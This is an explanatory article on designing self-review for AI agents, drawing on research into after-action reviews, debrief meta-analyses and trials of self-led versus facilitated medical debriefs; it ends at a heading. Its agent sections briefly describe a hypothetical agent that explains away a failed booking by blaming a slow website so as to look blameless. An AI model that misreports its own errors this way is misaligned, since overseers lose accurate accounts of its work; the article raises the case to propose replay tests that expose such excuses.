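# Designing self-review for AI agents from evidence on what makes debriefs improve performance

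## What a debrief is and what an agent's self-review is

A debrief is a structured review of a specific event, meant to improve later performance and not to assign blame or grades. Armies, hospitals and airlines hold debriefs, which are also called after-action reviews or after-event reviews. The people who did the work discuss what they intended, what happened and why, and then decide what to change.

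AI agents now do something similar. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can also examine its own finished or partly finished work with no person taking part, which is called a self-review. The agent may find a real mistake and do better work as a result, or it may fluently justify the mistake and then make it again. Psychologists have spent decades studying which debriefs help people, so their research is an obvious place to look for guidance on designing self-reviews, as long as we account for how the two practices differ.

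### The Army's after-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s to replace feedback that soldiers resented and often did not believe. Morrison and Meliza (1999) trace this history in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*. In the older exercises, umpires decided who had won a mock battle by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, their speed and how much noise they made. Well after the fighting ended, the senior umpire lectured the unit on its errors. The Army's researchers had a better model in the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall held during the Second World War, in which soldiers fresh from combat reconstructed the battle together.

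A better record of each exercise made the new kind of review workable. In 1973 the researchers fielded a training system for small infantry units in which every soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To "shoot" an opponent, a soldier read the number, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. The controller on the other side then declared the casualty, so hits no longer depended on an umpire's impression. In early trials of such systems, soldiers gathered on their own to work out what had happened, and the first formal after-action reviews developed around this equipment. Army studies found the training effective, but as Morrison and Meliza point out, nobody measured how much of the effect came from the review. The Army's early success is therefore weak evidence that reviews themselves improve performance.

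Debriefs also slipped back into the old style of critique. *Emergent Learning in Action*, published by The Systems Thinker, reports that expert observers at the National Training Center, which opened in California in 1981, at first analyzed what a unit had done wrong and left it with a checklist. Leaders grew defensive, and soldiers learned what to do without learning why. The center eventually turned its observers into facilitators, who lead a debrief without having taken part in the performance under review.

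The standard questions are short:

- What was supposed to happen?
- What happened?
- Why did it happen?
- What should we do next time?

Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, reports that Army guidelines give about a quarter of the time to the first two questions together, a quarter to the third and half to the last. Groups outside the Army tend to start with the causes. Garvin thinks this is a mistake, because people who have not agreed on the standard or the facts can argue about causes indefinitely. An Army objective might be to hit a tank moving at 20 miles per hour, at night, from 2,000 yards, with an 80 percent success rate, which leaves little doubt about whether the crew met it.

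Versions of the third question differ in a way that matters. In the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), the third step is to determine what was right or wrong with what happened, measured against the commander's intent. That is a judgement, whereas "why" asks for a cause. A platoon can agree that it arrived late and go home with no idea what delayed it. (The practice remains current: the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced a new manual devoted to it.)

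Garvin describes a case from Haiti that illustrates all four questions. Units clearing guns from suspected rebel strongholds were making little progress. In their first review, soldiers noted that local people were frightened of the military police's German Shepherds, so they put the dogs up front in the next town, and cooperation improved. In the second, they noted that they had met no women, so they gave one unit a female commander and saw further gains. The third review led them to search house to house, because people resisted more in the street than at home, and they secured still more guns. No unit kept to the old method for comparison, so the gains may have had other causes. But each time, the soldiers' explanation suggested a change, and they tested it in the next town.

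### What counts as a debrief

Researchers who pooled studies of debriefs defined a debrief by four elements and left out any study whose intervention lacked one of them.

| Element | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Active self-learning | Participants work out for themselves what happened and what to change | A coach telling people how to improve |
| Developmental intent | The main purpose is learning, without penalties | Performance appraisals |
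| Specific events | Discussion of a particular episode | General talk about someone's strengths and weaknesses |
| More than one source of information | Several team members, or one person and at least one outside source, such as an observer or a video | Keeping a diary; solitary reflection |

An agent reviewing a single run can easily meet the first and third requirements. It meets the second, that the review be purely developmental, only if the review isn't also used to decide whether the job counts as done. People rate performance less accurately when they know their ratings will be used for administrative decisions.

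Self-review usually falls short on the fourth element. By this definition, even an honest diary of reflections is not a debrief, because everything in it comes from the writer. The same is true when an agent rereads its work and consults only its own judgement. The pooled studies, which put the average gain in performance at roughly a quarter, contain no evidence about this kind of review. An agent comes closer to a debrief when it uses an external check, meaning evidence about correctness that does not come from the reviewer's own judgement, such as a test result. But the participants in those studies were all people, so the similarity justifies running a trial with agents but cannot replace one.

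Trauma debriefing is a different intervention with the same name. The psychologist and former firefighter Jeffrey Mitchell devised its best-known form in the 1980s for emergency crews who had been through a disturbing incident. People talk through the event and their reactions to it, with the aim of preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), not improving at a task. The evidence for it is poor. Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a review of 15 randomized trials, found no benefit from single sessions, and in one trial the odds of PTSD a year later were about two and a half times as high among those who had been debriefed. In *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, Stileman and Jones (2023) report objections that in the two trials with harmful results, the debriefed patients already had more severe injuries and were individual members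 of the public, while Mitchell had designed the method for teams. Their own meta-analysis, confined to trauma at work, still found no consistent benefit. These findings don't count against performance debriefs, because the pooled studies of performance debriefs excluded stress debriefing and measured a different outcome.

### Agents, run records, contexts and roles

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, choosing each one based on the text before it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that searches a database or runs a program. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes its next request,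 and the loop continues until the model stops.

The run record is the stored sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "transcript" and distinguishes it from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the flight is booked only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message can't tell whether the booking was made.

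The context is the text the model uses to produce its next token. It has a fixed maximum size, and models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up, so on long jobs the harness may replace it with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes this summary itself, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping tool outputs that it considers redundant. An agent that reviews a long job from its context may therefore be reading its own summary, which may omit the output that would have exposed an error. The run record still contains that output if the harness stores it in full.

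A full record can still be hard to use. Morrison and Meliza mention that trainers could sit through a 15-minute replay of a simulated tank engagement to discover that only two of a platoon's four tanks had fired, when they could have seen this at a glance in a table of rounds fired. Other records include what an agent did but not the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, notes that some models reason in hidden messages that outside developers may never receive.

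The *Model Spec* also sets out message roles. A conversation reaches the model as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model) or tool. The application sets these labels, so a developer can label text as the assistant's even if the model never wrote it. An experimenter can therefore present the same action to a model as its own work or as someone else's, and measure whether models are more lenient toward work presented as their own.

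A message's role also affects its authority. By default, the model must follow instructions in developer and user messages, but not those in assistant and tool messages. A lesson that an agent wrote for itself last week is therefore binding if the harness inserts it into a developer message, but not if a file-reading tool returns it.

### Three kinds of self-review

People use "self-review" and "reflection" for three practices that differ mainly in where the result ends up.

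An agent can revise during a task by drafting, criticizing the draft and changing it before handing over the work. Self-Refine (2023) is a well-known early method, though researchers already had models criticizing and revising their own drafts in 2022. The nearest human equivalent is the U.S. Army's informal review. The Army's guide describes a squad leader who halts after destroying an enemy observation post and uses pinecones to represent the squad's members while they talk through what happened. The squad can then correct its mistakes before the exercise continues. What an agent learns this way stays in its context and is normally lost when that context ends.

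An agent can also write a reflection and store it for later tasks, an approach that goes back to Reflexion (2023). The reflection is kept outside the context, and the harness or the agent loads it when it seems relevant. Anthropic describes Claude taking similar notes while playing a Pokémon game. Claude keeps maps and records which attacks work against which opponents, then rereads these notes after its context is reset. This kind of self-review is the closest to a debrief because it is meant to help with the next event. It is also riskier than revision, because a false lesson can mislead every later run that loads it, while a bad revision spoils only one piece of work.

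A developer can also train the model on its reflections, or on the improved work that came out of them, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The lesson then applies without anyone loading it. But nobody can delete it as they could delete a note from a file, so any checking it needs has to happen before the training.

### Detecting, locating, fixing and explaining away

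Correcting an error takes at least three abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures detecting that something is wrong, locating where it went wrong and producing a corrected answer. A single score for self-correction would hide that a model can do well on one of these and poorly on another. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, detected 82 percent of its errors and a Claude model only 10 percent, yet both corrected their errors at a higher rate than a stronger DeepSeek model.

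Locating an error is the least familiar of the three. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple method. The researchers turn a model's reasoning into a numbered list of steps, then ask the model for the number of the first step that contains a critical error, or zero if the reasoning is sound. Because zero is an option, the question also tests whether the model can detect an error. The steps in an agent's run record can be numbered similarly, though many are actions whose effects show up only later.

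Suppose the database holds no reservation in the flight booking example. Detection is noticing that the reservation is missing. Location is tracing the problem to step 14, where the agent passed over an error message from the payment tool. The fix is reading the message and entering the card details again. If the agent instead blamed the airline's slow website in its review, the explanation would sound plausible and make the agent look blameless.

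A rationalization is an explanation that excuses or defends an error and would not prevent it if acted on. Most explanations of an error imply a fix, which can be tested by replaying the run with the fix in place. For the slow website, this means restoring the state just before step 14, making the agent wait longer and letting it continue. Anthropic notes that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a single replay proves little, and the results have to be compared with replays in which nothing changes. If the booking fails in eight of ten unchanged replays and in eight of ten with the longer wait, the slow website was an excuse. If it fails in only one of ten when the agent has to read the payment tool's reply, the other explanation is somewhat more credible.

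Some explanations, such as "These things happen," imply no change, so as accounts of a real error they fail the test before anyone runs a replay. Such an explanation may still be the right thing to write when the agent made a sound decision and had bad luck. An explanation can also fail without being a rationalization, because an agent may blame itself, propose a fix and be wrong. The replay exposes that wrong diagnosis too, without anyone having to settle what the agent was trying to do when it wrote the review. A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because a fix can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, an agent told to wait might use the pause to reread the payment message.

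## How much debriefs help and which features matter

The usual estimate that debriefs improve performance by about 25 percent comes from a 2013 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Two researchers, who also drew up the four-part definition of a debrief given earlier, screened 1,561 references and kept 31 studies, which contained 46 independent samples. The samples total 2,136 units, each a person or a whole team depending on the study. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes, and participants had about three each.

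The studies measured performance in different ways, from simulator scores to experts' ratings, so the researchers converted every result to an effect size, d. This is the debriefed average minus the comparison average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Across all 46 samples, d averaged 0.67.

Three of the samples had very large effects of 4.71, 3.81 and 2.83 standard deviations. Without them, the average falls to 0.54. The researchers found nothing in the methods or subjects of these studies to explain the results, and they based most of their conclusions on the full set. The smaller average seems safer, because a few short conversations are unlikely to have moved anyone's performance by more than four standard deviations. Several of the findings about which features matter also depend on these three samples.

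The average effect was also much larger in studies that relied on subjective ratings (1.07) than in those with objective measures (0.58). Raters may have been generous to people they knew had been through a debrief, or they may have noticed improvements that the objective scores missed; we can't tell which from the averages. Even so, anyone testing self-review in agents should check whether the next run succeeds before asking any model whether the work has improved.

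A larger meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), pooled 107 effect sizes from 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average d of 0.79. The 2013 meta-analysis counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur also counted other outcomes, including knowledge, teamwork and attitudes such as confidence, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a research summary written for child welfare agencies. The newer result therefore doesn't show that debriefs became more effective after 2013, since a review can make people more confident without improving their performance.

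### What the 25 percent figure means

The figure doesn't mean that people who debrief get 25 percent more done, though many readers take it that way. A Rice University news release that draws on the same 46 samples invites that reading with its title, *Workplace teams that debrief outperform those that do not by 20 percent* (2018). Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018) also invite it when they write in *Debriefs* that well-conducted debriefs can improve team effectiveness by 25 percent. The figure isn't specific to teams either, because at least 23 of the 46 samples consisted of people debriefed as individuals.

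The percentages in the 2013 meta-analysis match a simple conversion from d:

percentage = 100 × (Φ(d) − 0.5)

Here Φ(d) is the share of a bell-shaped distribution that lies below a point d standard deviations above its average. For d = 0.67, Φ(d) is about 0.75. Half of the comparison group is below its average, so subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.25, or 25 percentage points. For d = 1.20, the largest average in the meta-analysis, Φ(d) is about 0.885, which gives the reported 38 percent. The conversion also reproduces the smaller reported figures, such as 10 percent for d = 0.25.

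The "25 percent" is therefore a gain in rank. If 100 people who had no debrief were ranked by performance, the average debriefed person would place above about 75 of them instead of 50. That number is about 71 using the average without the outliers, and about 79 using Keiser and Arthur's average.

The extra output from a given d depends on how much people's output varies to begin with. Suppose warehouse workers pack 100 boxes an hour on average. If the standard deviation is 10 boxes, a d of 0.67 means 6.7 more boxes an hour, or about 7 percent. If the standard deviation is 40, the same d means about 27 more boxes, or 27 percent. The conversion above gives a "25 percent improvement" in both cases.

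The groups also overlap a good deal, so many people who had no debrief still do better than people who had one. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a randomly chosen debriefed person would beat a randomly chosen comparison person about 68 percent of the time at d = 0.67 and about 65 percent at d = 0.54. That is a useful advantage for 18 minutes of discussion.

A trial with agents can report the share of tasks completed with and without a self-review, which readers can understand without any conversion. For example, the review might raise that share from 60 to 66 percent.

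### How much the benefit varies

The average effect can be positive even if some debriefs do nothing. The 2013 researchers therefore estimated how much the true effect varies between settings, after allowing for the chance variation that small samples produce. Without the three outliers, they put the middle 80 percent of true effects between 0.35 and 0.73, which would mean that nearly all the debriefs studied did some good. The same calculation on all 46 samples gives a range of about −0.1 to 1.5. Including the outliers therefore raises the average but makes it much less certain that any particular debrief will help.

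Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can reinforce an inaccurate account of the event, spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it, and lead to groupthink. An agent that rationalizes its errors fails in much the same way. There is much less evidence on which features separate good debriefs from bad ones.

Both meta-analyses look for the answer mainly by comparing groups of studies. One group might have used facilitators and another not, but the two may also have differed in their participants, tasks and measures. Random assignment within a study can't remove differences between studies. The comparisons are also sensitive to the three outliers, as the 2013 results show:

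| Comparison in the 2013 meta-analysis (number of samples) | d, all samples | d, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator (34) or no facilitator (2) | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.53 or 0.25 |
| High structure (13) or moderate structure (18) | 0.69 or 0.54 | 0.56 or 0.54 |
| Video or computer aids (33) or none (6) | 0.66 or 0.62 | 0.53 or 0.62 |
| Team debriefs aimed at team performance, with the team measured (10) or individuals measured (6) | 1.20 or 0.41 | 0.55 or 0.41 |
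| Individual debriefs aimed at the person's own performance (19) or the team's (2) | 0.71 or 0.39 | 0.56 or 0.39 |

The counts are for the full set. They leave out studies that didn't give enough information to classify.

### Who leads the review

In the 2013 meta-analysis, facilitated debriefs had three times the average effect of unfacilitated ones. Allen and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as one reason researchers consider trained facilitators critical. But the unfacilitated average comes from two samples with 53 units in total, too few to show what people can achieve when they review their own work. All three outliers had facilitators, and excluding those outliers lowers the ratio to about two. The 2013 researchers said that they could reach no definite conclusion.

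According to QIC-WD, Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis found that teams reviewing team performance did better when they led the review themselves, while individuals reviewing their own performance did better when a subject expert led it. This may be because team members saw different parts of the event and can correct one another, while a person alone needs someone else to point out what they missed. The setting may also matter. *Rapid Response After-Action Review* (Gonzalez, 2023) interprets the same meta-analysis as showing that short reviews led by a facilitator work best in healthcare.

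Trials that directly compare facilitator-led and self-led debriefs have tended to find little difference. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomized pilot, found no significant difference in teamwork, and *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education* reports similar results for self-led debriefs that use video.

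The finding about individuals is the relevant one for an agent that works alone, and it isn't encouraging. Such an agent has no teammates to contradict it and no expert to ask it awkward questions. Assigning the review to a second copy of the same model may add very little if the copy reads the same record with the same blind spots, whereas the human teams contained people who had seen and done different things.

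### Records of the event

The two meta-analyses differ most clearly on whether records help. In the 2013 analysis, debriefs with video or computer aids did about as well as those without, and slightly worse after outliers were removed. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews were more effective when participants had an objective record, such as a video or documents, instead of relying on memory.

The earlier result has several possible explanations. Only six samples had no aids, so the comparison is weak. The category of aids was also broad, covering any computer or electronic audio-video feedback that people used to review the event, whether or not it showed them anything new. The researchers also suggest that debriefs in published studies are designed and run with unusual care, which may have left little for a video to improve. And a recording can waste time if nobody knows where to look in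 it, as Army trainers found with their 15-minute tank replays.

According to QIC-WD, Keiser and Arthur's results show that the record mattered less when an expert led an individual's review. This may be because an expert who watched the event can say what happened, so a video adds less. If so, records should matter most when no such person is present, as with an unsupervised agent. The meta-analyses support this only indirectly, since neither was designed to study someone reviewing a full record alone.

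*A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser, 2024) concludes that researchers usually treat technology as a side issue and that designers have little guidance on how best to use it. The paper covered 91 studies describing 113 after-action reviews. Technology helped run the task itself in 92 percent of these reviews, for example through a simulator, and helped give feedback in 52 percent. The evidence from human debriefs favors giving the reviewer an objective record but offers much less help on how to present one.

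### Structure, length and difficulty

In the 2013 meta-analysis, more structured debriefs had larger effects, but the evidence for this trend is limited. The effect size was 0.32 for debriefs with no protocol, 0.54 for those with set goals but flexible procedures, and 0.69 for those with exact questions and procedures. However, the 0.32 comes from a single study, and removing outliers lowers the 0.69 to 0.56, almost the same as for debriefs with flexible procedures.

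Keiser and Arthur found that the amount of structure made little difference, and QIC-WD says that less-structured reviews can also work. Most of the apparent disagreement with the 2013 results disappears when the outliers are removed. Both analyses are consistent with the view that some structure is enough and a stricter script adds little.

Nearly every debrief that researchers could classify in the 2013 meta-analysis had at least specific goals, so its null result for structure doesn't show that structure is unnecessary. An instruction that tells an agent only to "reflect on your work" belongs with the unstructured debriefs, and the meta-analysis included just one study of those. The null result therefore doesn't support using such an instruction.

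Longer reviews also don't reliably help more. The 2013 researchers found almost no correlation between length and benefit in the 17 samples that reported both (r = 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Keiser and Arthur found that reviews longer than 20 minutes were more effective for individuals than for teams. Neither result translates into a number of tokens for an agent to use, but they give no reason to assume that longer reflection is better.

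Keiser and Arthur's follow-up, *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (2022), examined what strengthens or weakens the effect of a review. Gonzalez reports their conclusion that reviews are more effective after complex tasks, among which she includes medical crises and resuscitations. This may be because simple tasks leave people little to work out. If so, a trial of self-review on easy tasks could understate the benefit or miss it.

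### Matching the review to what it should improve

Alignment means the people in the debrief, the performance they try to improve and the performance researchers measure are all at the same level, either individual or team. For example, if a crew uses its debrief to discuss how its members hand over information, a test of how the crew works together would be aligned, but a test of each member's technical skill would not.

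Debriefs appeared to help more when performance was measured at the level the debrief targeted, team or individual. The 2013 researchers considered this their best-supported finding about what makes debriefs work. For team debriefs aimed at team performance, the effect was 1.20 when they measured the team and 0.41 when they measured individuals. Two of the three outliers are in the aligned group, though, and without them its average drops to 0.55, which removes most of the advantage. For individual debriefs the advantage holds up better, at 0.56 against 0.39, but the lower figure comes from two samples with 42 people. QIC-WD's summary of Keiser and Arthur also gives separate advice for teams reviewing team performance and individuals reviewing their own, which fits the idea that matching levels matters.

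Part of this effect may come from how researchers measure improvement. A crew that gets better at handovers has improved even if a test of technical skill doesn't detect it, so alignment may reveal a debrief's benefit without increasing it. Either way, a trial with agents needs follow-up tasks that use what the review covered. If the review concerns how an agent handles error messages from its tools, those tasks need to contain such messages. A general benchmark in which tools rarely fail could show no gain even if the lesson was good.

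### How far to trust the evidence

The weakest point is the design of the underlying studies. In 29 of the 46 samples in the 2013 meta-analysis, researchers compared the same people or teams before and after the debrief, without a separate control group. People usually improve with practice, so some would have done better the second time anyway. The 17 samples with an untreated control group showed an average effect of 0.72, or 0.52 without the outliers. These figures are close to the averages for the before-and-after studies, which is reassuring. The researchers argue that this similarity is evidence against the debriefed groups having been better to start with, but they could not rule this out because many studies didn't assign participants at random.

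Gonzalez's own project shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. She introduced structured reviews on one 40-bed unit of a military hospital, to follow each emergency call for the rapid response team. Staff submitted 17 reviews over 15 weeks. Safety incidents connected with such calls fell by 75 percent, but that figure covers all the hospital's adult inpatient units outside intensive care, and the project collected reviews from only one of them. The reviews might have helped elsewhere, since rapid response nurses had also been trained to lead them. But many other things can change in a hospital in four months, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell whether the reviews caused the fall.

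Most of the evidence also comes from training. Forty of the 46 samples used simulated tasks, and 28 came from medicine. The six samples from real work averaged 0.56, compared with 0.53 for simulations with outliers removed, so there is no sign that the benefit disappears on the job, though six samples are not many. The reliance on simulations is less of a problem for agents, because developers can test them in simulated environments too.

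The 2013 meta-analysis may also overstate the benefit of debriefs, because researchers are more likely to publish a benefit than a null result, and 29 of its 31 studies were published. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a thesis on undergraduate psychology courses, is the kind of study a literature search can miss. Students held reviews with their discussion groups over a semester, and the reviews did not improve their grades. The 2013 researchers calculated that it would take 108 missing samples with no effect to bring their average effect down to 0.20. The same formula gives about 74 if outliers are excluded from the average. Missing studies are therefore unlikely to account for all of the benefit unless there are a great many of them or some found harm.

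Most studies tested people soon after training. Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, describe the research on lasting effects as meager. In one earlier trial they cite, anesthetists debriefed after a simulated crisis scored 3.5 percent higher six to nine months later, while a control group's scores did not change. The gain might have been small because participants had only one practice session and therefore little debriefing.

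Muñoz and colleagues tried to design a study in which debriefs were more likely to help. They randomly assigned students to learn a computer game about escaping from a burning office building, with or without debriefs. After each of several practice sessions, students in the debrief group spent 10 minutes in pairs with a research assistant, answering questions about the result they had wanted, the result they got, which of their actions had helped or hurt, and what they would do next time. The other students read unrelated passages and answered questions about those instead.

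About 12 weeks later, 84 of the 96 students came back and tried to escape from a simulated hotel fire. Those who had held reviews lost more skill over the break but regained it faster, though both differences were small and not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that a sample of this size had an 86 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a large lasting benefit is unlikely in this task, but a small one remains possible.

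A lesson saved in a file doesn't change over 12 weeks, so an agent doesn't have to retain it as the students did. But the agent can still fail to load the lesson at the right moment, or fail to recognize that the burning hotel is the same kind of problem as the burning office.

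## Reviews that people run without a facilitator

Most research on self-led debriefs comes from medical simulation, in which doctors, nurses or students treat a mannequin, an actor or a computer-generated patient and then discuss how it went. Trained facilitators are expensive, so medical schools want to know when learners can manage without them. Self-led debriefs are the closest human counterpart to an agent's unsupervised self-review.

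### What a facilitator does

A facilitator keeps the discussion on the event, moves it from description to analysis, asks questions that people would rather avoid, and supplies expert knowledge. A written procedure can do some of these things more easily than others.

The order of a debrief is the easiest part to write down. Decker, Sapp and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice®*, describe phases in which learners review what the exercise was for, share their reactions, analyze what happened, and work out how to apply what they learned. A printed guide can list these phases and keep people on the subject. Boet (2016), in *Interprofessional team debriefings with or without an instructor*, found that operating-room teams discussed the intended topic, crisis management, with or without an instructor. But the teams without one relied heavily on a printed rating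 form, and their discussions were less orderly, with more people talking over each other.

Uncomfortable questions are harder to script, because a printed guide can prompt people to question their assumptions but can't detect an evasive answer. *Debriefing with Good Judgment* (Rudolph, 2007) draws on research at Harvard and MIT into how professionals learn to examine assumptions they normally take for granted. The researchers contrasted "self-correcting" habits with "self-sealing" ones, which protect an assumption from the evidence against it. In Rudolph's method, the facilitator states a concern openly and then asks about the reasoning behind the action, as in "Nobody gave oxygen for three minutes, which worried me. What did you think was wrong with the patient?"

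A chatbot can ask follow-up questions. *Debriefing in Virtual Reality Simulations for the Development of Counseling Competences* (Evangelou, Mulders and Träg, 2026) reports an experiment with 45 students that found similar gains in counseling skill after debriefs led by a chatbot and by a person. But it also cites research showing that chatbots tend to confirm what learners say when they should challenge it. *AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing* (Stocks, Place and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern. *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education*, a review of seven studies, found that AI has so far mostly assisted human facilitators rather than replaced them.

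A procedure can supply expert knowledge when someone has already worked out what counts as good performance and how to measure it. Stocks and colleagues describe an AI tutor for surgical simulators that measures how learners move their instruments and gives them feedback on what to improve. In a randomized trial, students who used it improved their technical performance more than students taught remotely by experts.

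*Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* (Michelet, Barre and colleagues, 2020) reports a more puzzling result from 28 midwifery students who used a laptop to practice resuscitating newborns. After each scenario, half of them received a computer debrief that marked each technical action green, orange or red. For non-technical skills, such as staying alert to the situation, the program only gave a one-sentence definition and asked the students to rate themselves. In the next scenario, experts who didn't know which students had been debriefed gave that group a median of 13.25 out of 16 for non-technical skills, against 9 for the others. Technical scores did not differ, so the debrief helped only with the skills that students had rated themselves. The researchers note that each scenario was harder than the last, which could have hidden technical progress. Two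 months later the debriefed group still had higher non-technical scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Trials with and without a facilitator

*Within-Team Debriefing Versus Instructor-Led Debriefing for Simulation-Based Education* (Boet, 2013) reports one of the better-designed comparisons. Thirty-six teams, each with an anesthesia trainee, a surgical trainee and a nurse, handled a 10-minute simulated crisis. They then reviewed it for 20 minutes, 19 teams with an instructor and 17 without, and every team could watch a video of it. After the review, each team handled a second crisis. Observers who did not know which teams had an instructor found that teamwork improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

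*Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education* (Kumar and Somerville, 2024) reviewed 18 studies with 2,459 learners, including this one. The table shows six of the comparisons.

| Participants (self-led / with facilitator) | Measure | Result for self-led debriefs |
|---|---|---|
| 36 operating-room teams, Toronto (17 / 19) | Observers' ratings of teamwork | No significant difference |
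| 55 nursing students, South Korea (26 / 29) | Observers' checklist of nursing performance | No significant difference |
| 57 first-year doctors, Hawaii (30 / 27) | Participants' ratings of their team and themselves | Higher team ratings (14.5 against 13.3); no significant difference in self-ratings |
| 57 nursing students, Seoul (31 / 26) | Observers' checklist of skills; written test | Worse skills; no significant difference in knowledge |
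| 124 nursing students, South Korea (62 / 62) | Written test; participants' confidence | No significant difference in knowledge; lower confidence (17.85 against 18.81) |
| 346 nursing students, Queensland (110 / 78, plus 158 in jointly led debriefs) | Questionnaire on reflective thinking | Lower scores |

Nine of the 18 studies found self-led and facilitator-led debriefs equal on at least one measure, but five of those nine also found self-led debriefs worse on another. Two more studies found self-led debriefs less effective, and only two found them better on any measure.

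Some of these measures are weak evidence of performance. The Hawaii doctors rated their own teams, and those without a facilitator may have given higher marks because nobody had pointed out their mistakes. The Toronto result is more trustworthy than the Seoul one because the Toronto observers didn't know which teams had had an instructor. The Seoul observers knew which students had had one and may have expected them to do better. However, such expectations don't explain every result that favors facilitators.

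Trials of physical skills have also had mixed results. *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education* cites studies in which learners who debriefed themselves did worse at cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and improved less at keyhole suturing than learners with a facilitator. In other studies, the two groups did equally well at inserting a cannula into a vein and at diagnosing heart murmurs. The article also describes a study in which nursing students scored significantly higher after facilitated debriefs, which both students and teachers preferred. Learners may sometimes do worse without a facilitator partly because they can't detect some of their own errors, such as giving chest compressions that are slightly too shallow.

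Jaffrelot, Boet and colleagues report more encouraging results in *Learning with our peers*. They randomized 61 medical students to debriefs led by an instructor or by fellow students and found equivalent outcomes. *Looking in the mirror* (Boet, 2011) is more relevant to an agent working alone, because the anesthesia trainees assessed their own performance using video. Their non-technical skills improved, and Boet concludes that such skills can be taught this way when no instructor is available.

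Self-led debriefs also seem to be better than no debrief. In a Swiss trial that Kumar and Somerville reviewed, 171 medical students took part in two simulated cardiac arrests. Between the two arrests, some teams spent three minutes reflecting with written instructions while the others interpreted X-rays. The share of time with hands on the patient rose by 6 percentage points more in the teams that reflected, and their coordination of compressions with breaths rose by 15 points more. Their defibrillation changed by 9 points less, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

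### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A recent pilot trial of debriefing with and without a facilitator had a null result, which proves little. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* randomized 12 pairs, each a trainee doctor and a nurse. The pairs treated four critically ill children in virtual reality and had 20 minutes to debrief after each case. Both groups used the same written script, but only one had a facilitator. A month later, raters who didn't know which group each pair was in watched videos of the pairs treating a mannequin and scored their teamwork from 0 to 10.

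The facilitated pairs improved on their pre-training scores by 1.2 points and the self-guided pairs by 1.4. The difference was −0.2, with a confidence interval (a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.1 to 0.7. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a self-guided advantage of 1.1 points and a facilitator advantage of 0.7, and the latter would be about half of either group's improvement.

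To show that self-guided debriefs are about as good as facilitated ones, researchers first have to decide how large a shortfall would matter. *Self-guided versus facilitator-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality simulation* (Sohlin, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) sets this margin at 0.5 points for a planned larger trial. Self-guided debriefs will count as "non-inferior" only if that trial's confidence interval rules out a shortfall that big, which the pilot's interval doesn't do.

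The pilot was too small to show whether facilitators make a difference. Two facilitated pairs dropped out because of sick leave, which left four facilitated pairs to compare with six unfacilitated ones. Sohlin and colleagues estimate from the pilot data that scores have a standard deviation of 0.63 points. If facilitators added 0.5 points, a trial of this size would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. The planned trial needs 20 pairs in each group. Its confidence interval should then extend about 0.4 points on either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to exclude a 0.5-point shortfall in the unfacilitated group if both groups improve equally.

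Both groups improved, but everyone also attended a lecture and a skills workshop and practiced on the virtual patients, so we can't tell whether either kind of debrief helped. Participants rated the facilitated debriefs 6.3 out of 7 for effectiveness and the self-guided ones 4.9. That doesn't establish which kind was better, because people who had to run their own debrief may have rated it lower out of doubt about how well they ran it.

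The same caution applies to the chatbot experiment with 45 students and to the Toronto trial with 36 teams, which concluded only that self-led debriefs "may be as effective". It also applies to trials of agents. A developer who runs 10 tasks with a self-review that uses little compute and 10 with one that uses more, and sees no significant difference, has not shown that the first is good enough.

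### What helps people review on their own

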